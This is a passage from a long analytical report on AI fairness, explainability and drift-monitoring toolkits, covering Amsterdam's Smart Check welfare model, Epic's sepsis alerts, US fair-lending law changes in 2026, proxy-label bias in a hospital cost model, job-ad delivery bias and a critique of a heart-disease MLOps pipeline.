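| Parents wrongly flagged more often, with a wider gap after reweighting | Journalists' analysis |
| More investigations instead of fewer | Pilot |
| No better than caseworkers at finding real problems | Pilot |
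| Women and Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Pilot |

The fairness check before release led to the discovery in the first row, and without it the city might have used a much worse model. But people still had to investigate real applications to make that discovery. The published accounts attribute none of the five discoveries to the model's readable curves. The curves showed staff how the model reached a score, but the city's main problem was whether the scores were right for the people now applying.

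Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, told the reporters: "The city has used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit." He thought the project was a bad idea from the start because no correction could make it legitimate to judge citizens by such predictions. A more favourable reading is that the city ran a limited trial, found that the model failed, and stopped before it affected many more people. The record supports this reading of the trial but also shows that the city's claims in the register were premature.

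The process was still unfair after the city stopped the model, because it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to caseworkers also meant choosing a biased process. A deployment gate can lead to the same choice if it compares a model only with a fixed standard and not with whatever the organisation will use instead.

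### Limits of the journalists' data

European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city, whose staff ran them on the real data and returned totals. The journalists had to trust these totals, but they found no sign of manipulation, and the numbers largely agreed with unpublished internal reports.

However, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding would explain. The overall findings were the same.

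The totals covered eight characteristics separately, including gender, Dutch citizenship and parenthood. They can't show how the model treated women with a migration background, a group de Zwart had specifically warned about. Testing that requires counts for the combined group, which might be very small because the pilot had only 1,600 applications.

The accounts also disagree about the role of caseworkers in the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applicants. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers comes from a comparison with an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

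### A sepsis alarm that outsiders checked

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save the patient's life. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

The best-known outside test came three years later, in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

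*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that the model detected 33% of the stays with sepsis, and that 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Sepsis occurred in about 70 of every 1,000 stays. The model would therefore have flagged about 23 of those 70 and missed the other 47, while also flagging roughly 170 stays without sepsis.

That is about eight flagged hospital stays for each one with sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management*, another review, reports about 109 alerts per true case. The figures probably differ because the first counts hospital stays and the second counts individual alerts, which can recur for the same patient. The second figure may be closer to a nurse's daily experience.

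Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Billing codes are a proxy label, like the cost of care when a health programme uses it to represent need. A toolkit that measured accuracy against those codes could have reported a good result every month.

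The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. An alarm that sounds after the doctor has begun treatment can look accurate even if it is useless. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the hospital, so one hospital could not rely on another's evaluation of the same software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the original version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

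### When Covid arrived

Sepsis alerts changed quickly when the pandemic began. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each hospital system's first Covid case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

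Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If only patients without alerts had left and the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would have reached 14%. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. A drift monitor could have detected the rise in alerts, possibly sooner, but the hospital would still have had to decide whether the alerts were wrong or its patients were at greater risk. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study doesn't show which was true. They add that even correct alerts might not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis.

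### What has changed in the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it combines many decision trees, learns from each hospital's own records and replaces the earlier definition of sepsis with a clinical one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version triggered the real alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. To make the comparison fair, they set each version's threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

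| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site and threshold, but staff still had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

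The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or send its nurses too many alerts. Similarly, Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 led to too many investigations when the city applied it to ordinary applicants instead of past investigations.

The results also leave out some of the most urgent patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. Between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and dropped out of the analysis.

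In live use, a false alarm can also count as a correct alert. The clinical definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff order antibiotics and test a sample for infection, and an alert may prompt a doctor to do both. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had stayed at their earlier levels, so this probably didn't distort the results much. They also found no major differences in the model's accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group.

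The study did not test whether the new version saves lives. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Fairness that changes after release

The sepsis studies followed accuracy over months, but fairness drift, a change over time in the gap between groups, can take years to appear. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 1.74 million operations at hospitals for American veterans. They used records from 2013 to build three models, which predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days, and ran them on every quarter from 2014 to 2023. No doctor used the predictions, so the study shows what a hospital would have seen if the models had not changed how doctors acted.

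The researchers also ran a second copy of each model with automatic updates. A drift detector monitored each model's calibration, and when it worsened for patients as a whole, the system made the smallest adjustment that would restore it. The adjustments changed how the model converted its output into a risk but did not rebuild its decision trees, so the study tests recalibration, not full retraining.

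All three original models became less accurate over the decade, and the gap in accuracy between women and men widened in each.

| Model | Updates in ten years | Accuracy gap between women and men, without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital | 6 | Widened | Stayed near its original size |
| Death | 2 | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Widened | No clear improvement |

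The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Updating the model improved its predictions for both groups but did not close the new gap between them.

One reason is that each update applied the same correction to everyone with the same score. Suppose the model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk, and the true rate is 10% among the 900 men but 6% among the 100 women. The update lowers everyone's estimate to the overall rate, 9.6%. The average is now right, but the estimate is slightly too low for men and still far too high for women.

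A gap can also narrow because a model gets worse for one group. In the original pneumonia model, calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them shrank. Updating the model helped men more than women and left a larger gap than the original model had in later years. Monitoring only the gap would have favored the original model, even though its calibration for men had worsened.

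At the start, in 2013, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, but among patients who developed pneumonia, the share it identified was 18 points lower for women. Pneumonia was rarer among women, and a model can be highly accurate on a rare illness by correctly clearing healthy people while missing many of the sick. If the model is meant to find patients who need extra care, the share of sick patients it identifies matters more than its overall accuracy.

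Women accounted for only 9% of the operations in the study, so their quarterly results are less certain. The researchers compared only Black and White patients because other groups were too small. They tested many trends and used a stricter threshold than usual instead of correcting for the number of tests. The broad finding is still persuasive despite these limits, because fairness changed in several ways and updates for the whole population sometimes helped, sometimes did nothing and sometimes widened a gap.

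### What live records can attribute to a toolkit

Records from live use can disprove a claim about a model. Smart Check met the city's chosen standard of fairness by nationality before the pilot, but during the pilot it showed a gap in the other direction. A model that passes a fairness check once therefore won't necessarily stay fair.

Crediting a toolkit with a discovery is much harder. Amsterdam found the reversal by counting investigators' findings for each group, which can be done with most fairness software or a spreadsheet. At Michigan, nurses warned of problems with the sepsis alerts. Neither case shows what the same people would have noticed with different tools.

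The comparison of the two sepsis models suggests part of a better study design. One version could run silently because a score that nobody sees doesn't affect the patient. Two monitoring products could watch the same model in the same way, and researchers could record which faults each one detected. This would test only the software, because staff who have learned of a fault from one dashboard can't show whether they would have found it with another.

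A hospital group could test the whole process in live use by randomly assigning integrated or separate tools to its hospitals. After a year, auditors who didn't know which hospital had which tools could search every hospital for harms and record how many the staff had already found. Such a trial is feasible for widely used products, such as the sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals run.

Until someone does this, the public record will also be uneven. Reporters could examine Smart Check because Amsterdam had measured its own bias and released the results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. When an organisation reports no fairness problem, its model may be fair or may never have been tested for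 bias.

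## One framework for lending, healthcare and marketing

A toolkit calculates the gap in selection rates the same way for loans, hospital programmes and job adverts, but what the gap means depends on the field. A ten-point gap between men and women might be unlawful in a mortgage model, medically correct in a heart-disease model, and the result of other companies' bids in an advertising campaign. The table compares the three fields, using American law as of early December 2026.

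| | Lending | Healthcare | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harms | Refusing people who would repay, or lending to people who can't | Missing people who need care, or treating people who don't | People never hear of a job, home or loan |
| What the recorded outcome stands for | Repayment, known only for approved loans | Often a bill or a billing code, in place of illness or need | A click or purchase, in place of interest or benefit |
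| Protected attributes | Mostly missing for race, except in mortgages | Usually on file for age and sex, often for race | Platforms know or estimate them, while advertisers see totals at most |
| When outcomes arrive | After months or years | After hours for sepsis, years for some diseases | After seconds for clicks, weeks for purchases |
| Who needs the explanation | The refused applicant and the bank's examiners | The clinician and the patient | The advertiser and regulators, since people who never saw an advert can't ask about it |
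| What the law asks | Reasons for refusals and no intentional discrimination, plus limits on unequal effects in housing and some states | No discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and safety review for models that count as medical devices | Strict rules for housing, jobs and credit, and few for most other goods |

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Explanations fit lending better than the other two fields because the law requires roughly what SHAP produces. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender must give a refused applicant the principal reasons in writing. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, the notice must name specific inputs that the lender considered, but need not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant. Official commentary suggests that more than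 four reasons may not mean much to a consumer.

The review warns that regulators may ask questions if two similar models give the same applicant different reasons, and it recommends testing whether explanations are stable. Some of its authors worked for H2O.ai and SolasAI, which both took part in FinRegLab's test of vendors, so these authors had an interest in lenders adopting such methods.

A counterfactual is also more useful to a borrower than to a patient. If a bank's model would approve an applicant who owed 2,000 less, paying off that amount gets her the loan, as long as nothing else changes. A patient wants a healthier heart, and changing one input to lower his risk score may not improve his heart.

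### When unequal results break lending law

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Until July 2026, Regulation B stated that a lender's policy with such an impact might be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy could not reasonably meet as well.

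The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has removed that warning. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April, concludes that the act does not recognise disparate impact. A lender still breaks the law by using a neutral-looking input as a proxy to intentionally favour or harm a group. The rule takes effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), which adds that courts may disagree with the agency.

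Opponents told the CFPB that disparate impact matters especially for automated models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answered that intentionally using proxies remains unlawful, and that liability for unequal effects could burden AI developers and make it harder to expand credit. A toolkit can provide only part of the evidence the new test requires. Explanations may show that a model relies on postcodes, and the bank can check whether postcodes track race, but neither shows why the bank chose to use them.

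Other laws still cover unequal effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages. The states are also moving apart from the federal agencies:

- The Federal Trade Commission has ended its own disparate-impact enforcement, as Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August.
- Fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and healthcare, among other fields, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.
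- New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025. Lawyers for the Mortgage Bankers Association, which is suing to stop them, call them "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation", as Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, reports.

The federal change may not last either. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn it, according to a press release from an organisation that represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

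For now, the same approval gap can have different legal consequences for different products. The bank in the earlier examples approves women at 0.75 times the rate of men. If it uses the model for mortgages, that ratio could support a claim under the Fair Housing Act. If it uses the model for credit cards in a state without its own rule, the CFPB no longer treats the gap alone as a violation. The bank can calculate the ratio the same way for both products, but it needs different rules for responding to the result.

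Measuring the gap has also become more legally sensitive. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race or sex to test their own policies. The agency declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also argued that fear of liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which may violate the Constitution. That argument doesn't make measurement itself unlawful, but a bank should ask its lawyers before it lets a toolkit adjust decisions. Less data may also be available. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule from May 2026 removes denial reasons, prices and detailed racial categories from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.

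The choice of fairness measure also depends on the field. According to the 2021 review, researchers have concentrated on equal error rates, and some software has followed them, while American regulators and courts have usually looked at approval rates. Suppose that 70% of men and 50% of women in a dataset repaid, and that in each group a model approves 80% of those who repaid and 10% of those who defaulted. The model satisfies equalised odds, but it approves 59% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.76. A lender that chose models by error rates alone could therefore make its legal position worse.

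Banks also lost an older reason to adopt such checks. On 17 April 2026 three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or misused. The new guidance still covers testing, monitoring, clear responsibilities and the validation of vendors' products. However, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, explains that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A vendor's claim that its toolkit is "required by model risk guidance" is therefore out of date.

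### The Upstart monitorship

A dispute at Upstart, an American online lender that uses AI to assess borrowers, shows how much people must still judge for themselves after the measurements are complete. From 2020 to 2024 the law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart's lending model under an agreement between the company, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. It worked with two specialist statistics firms and published four reports.

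According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), the monitor found no evidence of unequal prices or of inputs that acted as close proxies for protected groups, but Black applicants were less likely to be approved. An explanation tool that searched for a suspicious input might therefore have reassured Upstart while the approval gap remained. Several ordinary inputs, such as income and credit history, can together produce a gap that none of them would produce alone.

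Relman Colfax measured the approval gap without adjusting for applicants' creditworthiness. Under its method, a gap required a search for a less discriminatory model that would serve the business about as well, but did not prove discrimination. By September 2022 the monitor had found a model that probably qualified. Upstart had already updated its model by then, as can easily happen during a thorough audit, so Relman Colfax recommended that the company apply the search to its current and future models instead of adopting that alternative.

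Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how close the alternative's performance had to be to the original's. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but argued that adopting the alternative would make its model less accurate, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024). The monitor objected to requiring an alternative's measured performance to exactly equal the original's, because all such measurements are uncertain.

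Suppose a lender tests each model on a separate sample of 10,000 approved loans, and 5.0% default under the original and 5.2% under the alternative. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. The alternative might be slightly worse or slightly better, but a rule that demands exact equality would reject it anyway. A lender could reasonably refuse to risk a rise of 0.8 points, but no toolkit can determine what cost is acceptable to that lender.

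Upstart also described unequal approvals as an industry-wide problem stemming from decades of racial inequity, in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may well explain the gap, but it did not remove the duty to look for a better model under the disparate-impact standard of the time. If the courts uphold the 2026 rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act will no longer impose that duty, and a lender in Upstart's position could keep the original model unless another law applied.

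### A hospital model with the wrong target

In healthcare, a model may pass every check because the recorded outcome is wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that American hospitals used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

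The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The cause was unequal spending. Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The model learned that pattern correctly and therefore scored Black patients as needing less help than equally sick White patients.

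A fairness check on selection rates would have found no bias against Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the model selected them about one and a half times as often as White patients. But the researchers calculated that if the hospital had chosen equally sick patients regardless of race, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected.

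Checks on errors can also pass if they treat cost as the true outcome. In the invented example below, a hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups. Group B's patients are sicker but receive less care than Group A's for the same illness.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need extra care | 200 | 300 |
| Patients with high costs, all of whom need care | 150 | 150 |
| High-cost patients the model flags | 120 | 120 |
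| Other patients the model flags, none of whom needs care | 30 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 15% | 15% |
| True positive rate, measured by cost | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, measured by cost | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of patients in need whom the model flags | 60% | 40% |

The model satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and equal precision, yet a patient in need has a 60% chance of selection in group A and a 40% chance in group B. Only the last row measures selection by need, and the toolkit can't calculate that row from data that record only cost.

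The explanations would probably look sensible too. They would rank earlier costs, diagnoses and medicines highly, which a good model of future costs should use. Race was not an input to the real model. Drift monitors would raise no alerts as long as patients, costs and care followed the old pattern, because the fault was there from the start.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing scores with a separate measure of health taken from patients' records. When they trained a model to predict chronic illnesses instead of costs, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They also worked with the model's maker on a target that combined health and cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score. A toolkit could easily have compared scores with health, but someone first had to question whether cost measured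 need and add a health measure to the data.

### Adverts whose audience no single model chooses

In marketing, the harm can arise from how models interact. When an employer advertises a job on a social network, the employer chooses an audience, the platform predicts who will respond, and an auction compares the advert with others competing for the same person's attention. The auction may treat people differently even if the employer's own model treats them alike.

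Suppose an employer bids 2 cents to show a job advert to any man or woman. A shoe company bids 3 cents to reach women, but enters only half of the auctions for them. If men and women use the platform equally, the job advert reaches every man and half of the women, so men make up two-thirds of its audience. Neither company intended this, and checking the employer's model would not reveal it.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a real advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. They targeted men and women equally, but over 20% more men saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so lack of interest was a poor explanation. Fewer women saw the advert because advertisers had to pay more to reach them.

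The platform's predictions can also skew who sees an advert. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job adverts on Facebook with the same target audience and budget. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The system had shown adverts to the people it predicted would respond, as it was designed to do.

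The remedy therefore had to come from the platform. In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a case in which the US Department of Justice accused it of discrimination in housing adverts. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which works in a loop:

1. It measures the sex and estimated race of the audience that has seen an advert, as group totals.
2. It compares them with the wider audience that was eligible to see the advert.
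3. It adjusts Meta's bids in later auctions to bring the two closer together, and then measures again.

The settlement set a standard specific to the covered housing adverts. By the end of 2023, the two audiences had to differ by no more than 10% in sex for 91.7% of these adverts, and in estimated race for 81%. An outside reviewer checked the results, and a court retained oversight until June 2026. Few toolkits come with such a precise target, a named reviewer and a penalty for missing the target.

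Even so, equal shares do not guarantee more opportunity. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, pointed out that the settlement's metric was based on views instead of people reached, and that Meta could satisfy it by showing an advert to fewer people in every group. In their experiments, the system reduced the differences between groups but raised advertisers' cost per person reached. With a fixed budget, fewer people would hear about a flat or a job, yet a monitor that tracked only the gap between groups would record a success.

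In 2021 IBM began studying bias in advertising, including in a Covid vaccination campaign by the Ad Council, an American non-profit, and in 2022 it released a version of AI Fairness 360 for advertisers. Such a tool can compare how groups in a campaign's records responded, and an advertiser could use the results to change its wording or move its budget. The tool can't correct the platform's auction, and if the records cover only people who saw the advert, they leave out those harmed by not being shown it.

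The law on credit adverts has loosened as well. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging everyone else. According to Rouzer, the previous rules had stopped lenders from leaving Black communities out of their marketing. A lender's marketing and mortgage teams may now face quite different legal limits on the same gap between groups.

### One pipeline tested on three heart datasets

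*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of a reusable framework. It combines fairness checks, SHAP and LIME explanations, correction of the training data, and drift monitoring in one automated process. The process blocks a model's release if the selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates of men and women differ by more than 0.05. It retrains the model if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic exceeds 0.20 after release.

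All three datasets concern heart disease, so the test provides little evidence about lending or marketing. The first contains records of 303 patients from Cleveland. The second, called Statlog, has 270 records with the same inputs, and most of them appear to duplicate Cleveland records. The third has 70,000 records from the data-sharing site Kaggle.

The limit on selection rates is a poor choice for the Cleveland data. Of the 206 men, 114 have heart disease (55%), compared with 25 of the 97 women (26%). A perfect model would flag exactly those people and make no errors for either sex, but the pipeline would block it because its selection rates would differ by 0.30. To reduce the gap to 0.05, the model would have to wrongly flag about 25 of every 100 women or miss heart disease in about 25 of every 100 men.

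Combining the limits makes the problem worse. If men and women have the same error rates, then

$$\text{gap in selection rates}=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times\text{gap in base rates}$$

A useful model has a high true positive rate (TPR) and a low false positive rate (FPR), so the gap in selection rates has to be large. Allowing the error rates to differ by 0.05 helps only a little, because TPR − FPR among men still can't exceed (0.05 + 0.05)/0.30, or about one-third. On these patients, a model that meets both limits can be right at most about 70% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that predicts that everyone is healthy.

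Hossain and colleagues nevertheless report a corrected model with 86% accuracy, a selection gap of 0.04 and an error-rate gap of 0.03. These three figures can't all describe the original mix of patients. The fairness figures may have come from the reweighted data. Reweighting makes the disease equally common in men and women, so a model can have nearly equal selection rates in the reweighted data but not in the original mix.

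The starting figures are also puzzling. The paper reports an uncorrected model with 88% accuracy, an error-rate gap of exactly zero and a selection gap of 0.31. With equal error rates, that accuracy would produce a selection gap of only about 0.23. The diagnoses themselves would give a gap close to 0.31 with no difference in errors, and the researchers say they ran the first audit before training any model. The headline result is a fall in bias from 0.31 to 0.04, but the starting figure may reflect a real difference in illness.

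On the Kaggle data, models passed without any correction, which Hossain and colleagues take as evidence that the process is reusable. A simpler explanation is that the result depended more on the base rates than on the pipeline. About half of both the men and the women in that dataset have heart disease, so a model can meet the limit on selection rates with almost no correction.

The monitoring results should be read with similar caution. The paper refers to results "in production", but the 30-day drift test was a simulation. It says in one place that the selection gap stayed at or below 0.05, and in another that it was 0.07 and still compliant. A gap of 0.07 would fail the release gate but pass a looser limit of 0.10 that the researchers used in an earlier audit. At a minimum, a reusable framework needs one recorded limit for each purpose.

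Their analysis of medical usefulness is not very encouraging either. It weighs correct treatment against unnecessary treatment when doctors treat anyone with at least a 15% risk. The model scored 0.412 and treating everybody scored 0.411, a difference equivalent to finding one more sick patient per 1,000 without treating any more healthy ones. Correcting the model did preserve its usefulness, as the researchers say, but at this threshold it was barely more useful than treating everybody to begin with.

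Ten clinicians also rated the explanations, giving SHAP's overall ranking of inputs 4.5 out of 5, counterfactuals 4.2 and LIME 3.1. One liked counterfactuals because "I can tell the patient what to change". According to the example they saw, lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce a patient's risk by 15%. That figure is the change in the model's output, and only a study of treatment could show whether the patient's real risk would fall as much. The pilot measured whether clinicians found the explanations useful but didn't test whether their decisions improved.

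The pipeline usefully stores each model's explanations and fairness results with the model, and its automatic gate is harder to forget than a voluntary report. To test reuse fairly, evaluators would run the same software on lending, healthcare and marketing data, let specialists in each field choose the limits, and record which parts had to change.

### What to share and what to set locally

The strongest case for a shared framework is record-keeping. A company that lends money, runs a staff clinic and advertises could record every model's version, data, test results, approvals and alerts in one format. An auditor would then know where to look, and a team could reuse another team's code for calculating confidence intervals or matching predictions to outcomes that arrive late.

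Skills also transfer between fields. An analyst who has learned in lending that a small sample can create a false gap will recognise the same problem in a clinic. Shared oversight could also catch errors that specialists repeat when they work separately. A review committee that had seen cost used in place of medical need might ask whether clicks are a good measure of interest in a job.

American bank regulators take a similar approach in their new guidance. They apply common principles to development, testing and responsibility, but warn that a practice that works for one bank may not work for another that uses a model for a different purpose. In its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve also expects practices to vary with a bank's risks and use of models.

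| Part of the framework | Share across fields | Set for each use |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A required description of what the label measures | The label, and a separate measure to test it against |
| Explanations | Software, storage and stability tests | The comparison group, the wording and the reader |
| Fairness | Formulas, sample-size warnings and confidence intervals | Groups, measure, allowed gap and legal review |
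| Drift | Data collection and delivery of alerts | Time window, threshold and how to obtain true outcomes |
| Release | A record of who approved the model and why | The limits, and what replaces a blocked model |

The risk comes from default settings. If the lending team's limit of 0.05 appears automatically in the clinic's dashboard, a busy analyst may keep it. Users in earlier studies similarly kept measures from example code, and governance tools have included the four-fifths rule, which comes from hiring. A shared product could reduce this risk by leaving the local settings blank and not running the release gate until someone enters a value and a reason.

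That would take time, which integration is supposed to save, and people who know the field. In their review of industry practice, Deng, Balayn and colleagues recommend evaluating a tool together with the organisation that uses it, rather than as a separate product. Their evidence comes mainly from a few countries. About 80% of the 161 studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia, so even a framework that suited American banks and hospitals might need further changes elsewhere.

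### Models that generate text

Suppose the bank also uses a language model to summarise loan applications for its staff. Drift monitoring is the easiest of the three checks to apply to this model. The bank can track changes in the length and subject of the applications and in the summaries. It should also rerun a fixed set of test applications regularly, because the supplier may update the model even when the bank's customers have not changed.

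Fairness checks still work when the text leads to a countable decision, such as an approval. The bank can also change only the name on an application, from a man's to a woman's, and compare the two summaries. A person or another model must then judge whether one is less favourable, and that judgement can be biased too.

Feature attribution transfers least well. SHAP divides a single number, but a summary contains hundreds of word choices. The bank could calculate attributions for one word or for a final yes or no, but they would not explain why the summary left out an applicant's savings. The model's own explanation may not match what affected its answer. Checking each summary against the original application would be more useful. The new model risk guidance won't help the bank decide how to do this because it excludes generative AI. The OCC says regulators plan to ask for public comments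 on banks' use of generative AI.

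## Outside reviews of the toolkits and of vendors' claims

In *Risky Analysis*, written for the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined official advice on which tools to use to check AI models. They found problems in seven of 18 AI governance tools (39%). They use that term for anything that helps people map, measure or manage the risks of AI, from questionnaires to software.

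The reviewers started with more than 30 items, mostly from governments and international organisations, and kept the 18 that fully met their definition. They sampled across regions and types of organisation, not at random, and did not test commercial platforms such as Fiddler. The 39% figure therefore cannot show what share of toolkits on the market have faults.

Kaye and Dixon counted a tool if it mentioned, recommended or included SHAP, LIME, the four-fifths rule or a software package that draws on that rule. They call such uses "off-label", a term for prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose.

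| Governance tool | Method in question | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's terms for buying AI | LIME | A possible way to explain a model |
| Inter-American Development Bank's handbook | Shapley values | Explained in a workbook |
| India's responsible-AI paper | SHAP, LIME | Mentioned |
| Singapore's fairness method for financial firms | Four-fifths rule, AI Fairness 360, Aequitas, SHAP, LIME | Mentioned, with a warning that explanation methods may introduce bias |
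| Singapore's AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | Part of the software |
| US Government Accountability Office's framework | AI Fairness 360 | An example of guidance to consider |
| OECD's catalogue of tools | All of the above and others | 15 entries |

### An American hiring rule in other settings

The guidelines behind the four-fifths rule treat a ratio below 80% only as a general sign of adverse impact. They allow that a ratio above 80% can still reflect adverse impact and that one below it may not. In June 2023 the head of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law called the rule "a check" and warned that smaller differences could also amount to disparate impact.

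Software that keeps the 80% threshold but drops these qualifications can mislead. If a bank approves 95% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of approval rates is about 0.95 and the model passes easily. But the bank refuses 5% of men and 10% of women, so women are twice as likely to be refused. How large the gap looks depends on whether the test compares approvals or refusals, and the rule was written for hiring, where employers count the people they select.

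Kaye and Dixon also warn of "fairness gerrymandering", in which a model looks fair to each broad group but treats a combination of groups badly. In this invented example, each cell has 100 applicants:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 | 30 | 50% |
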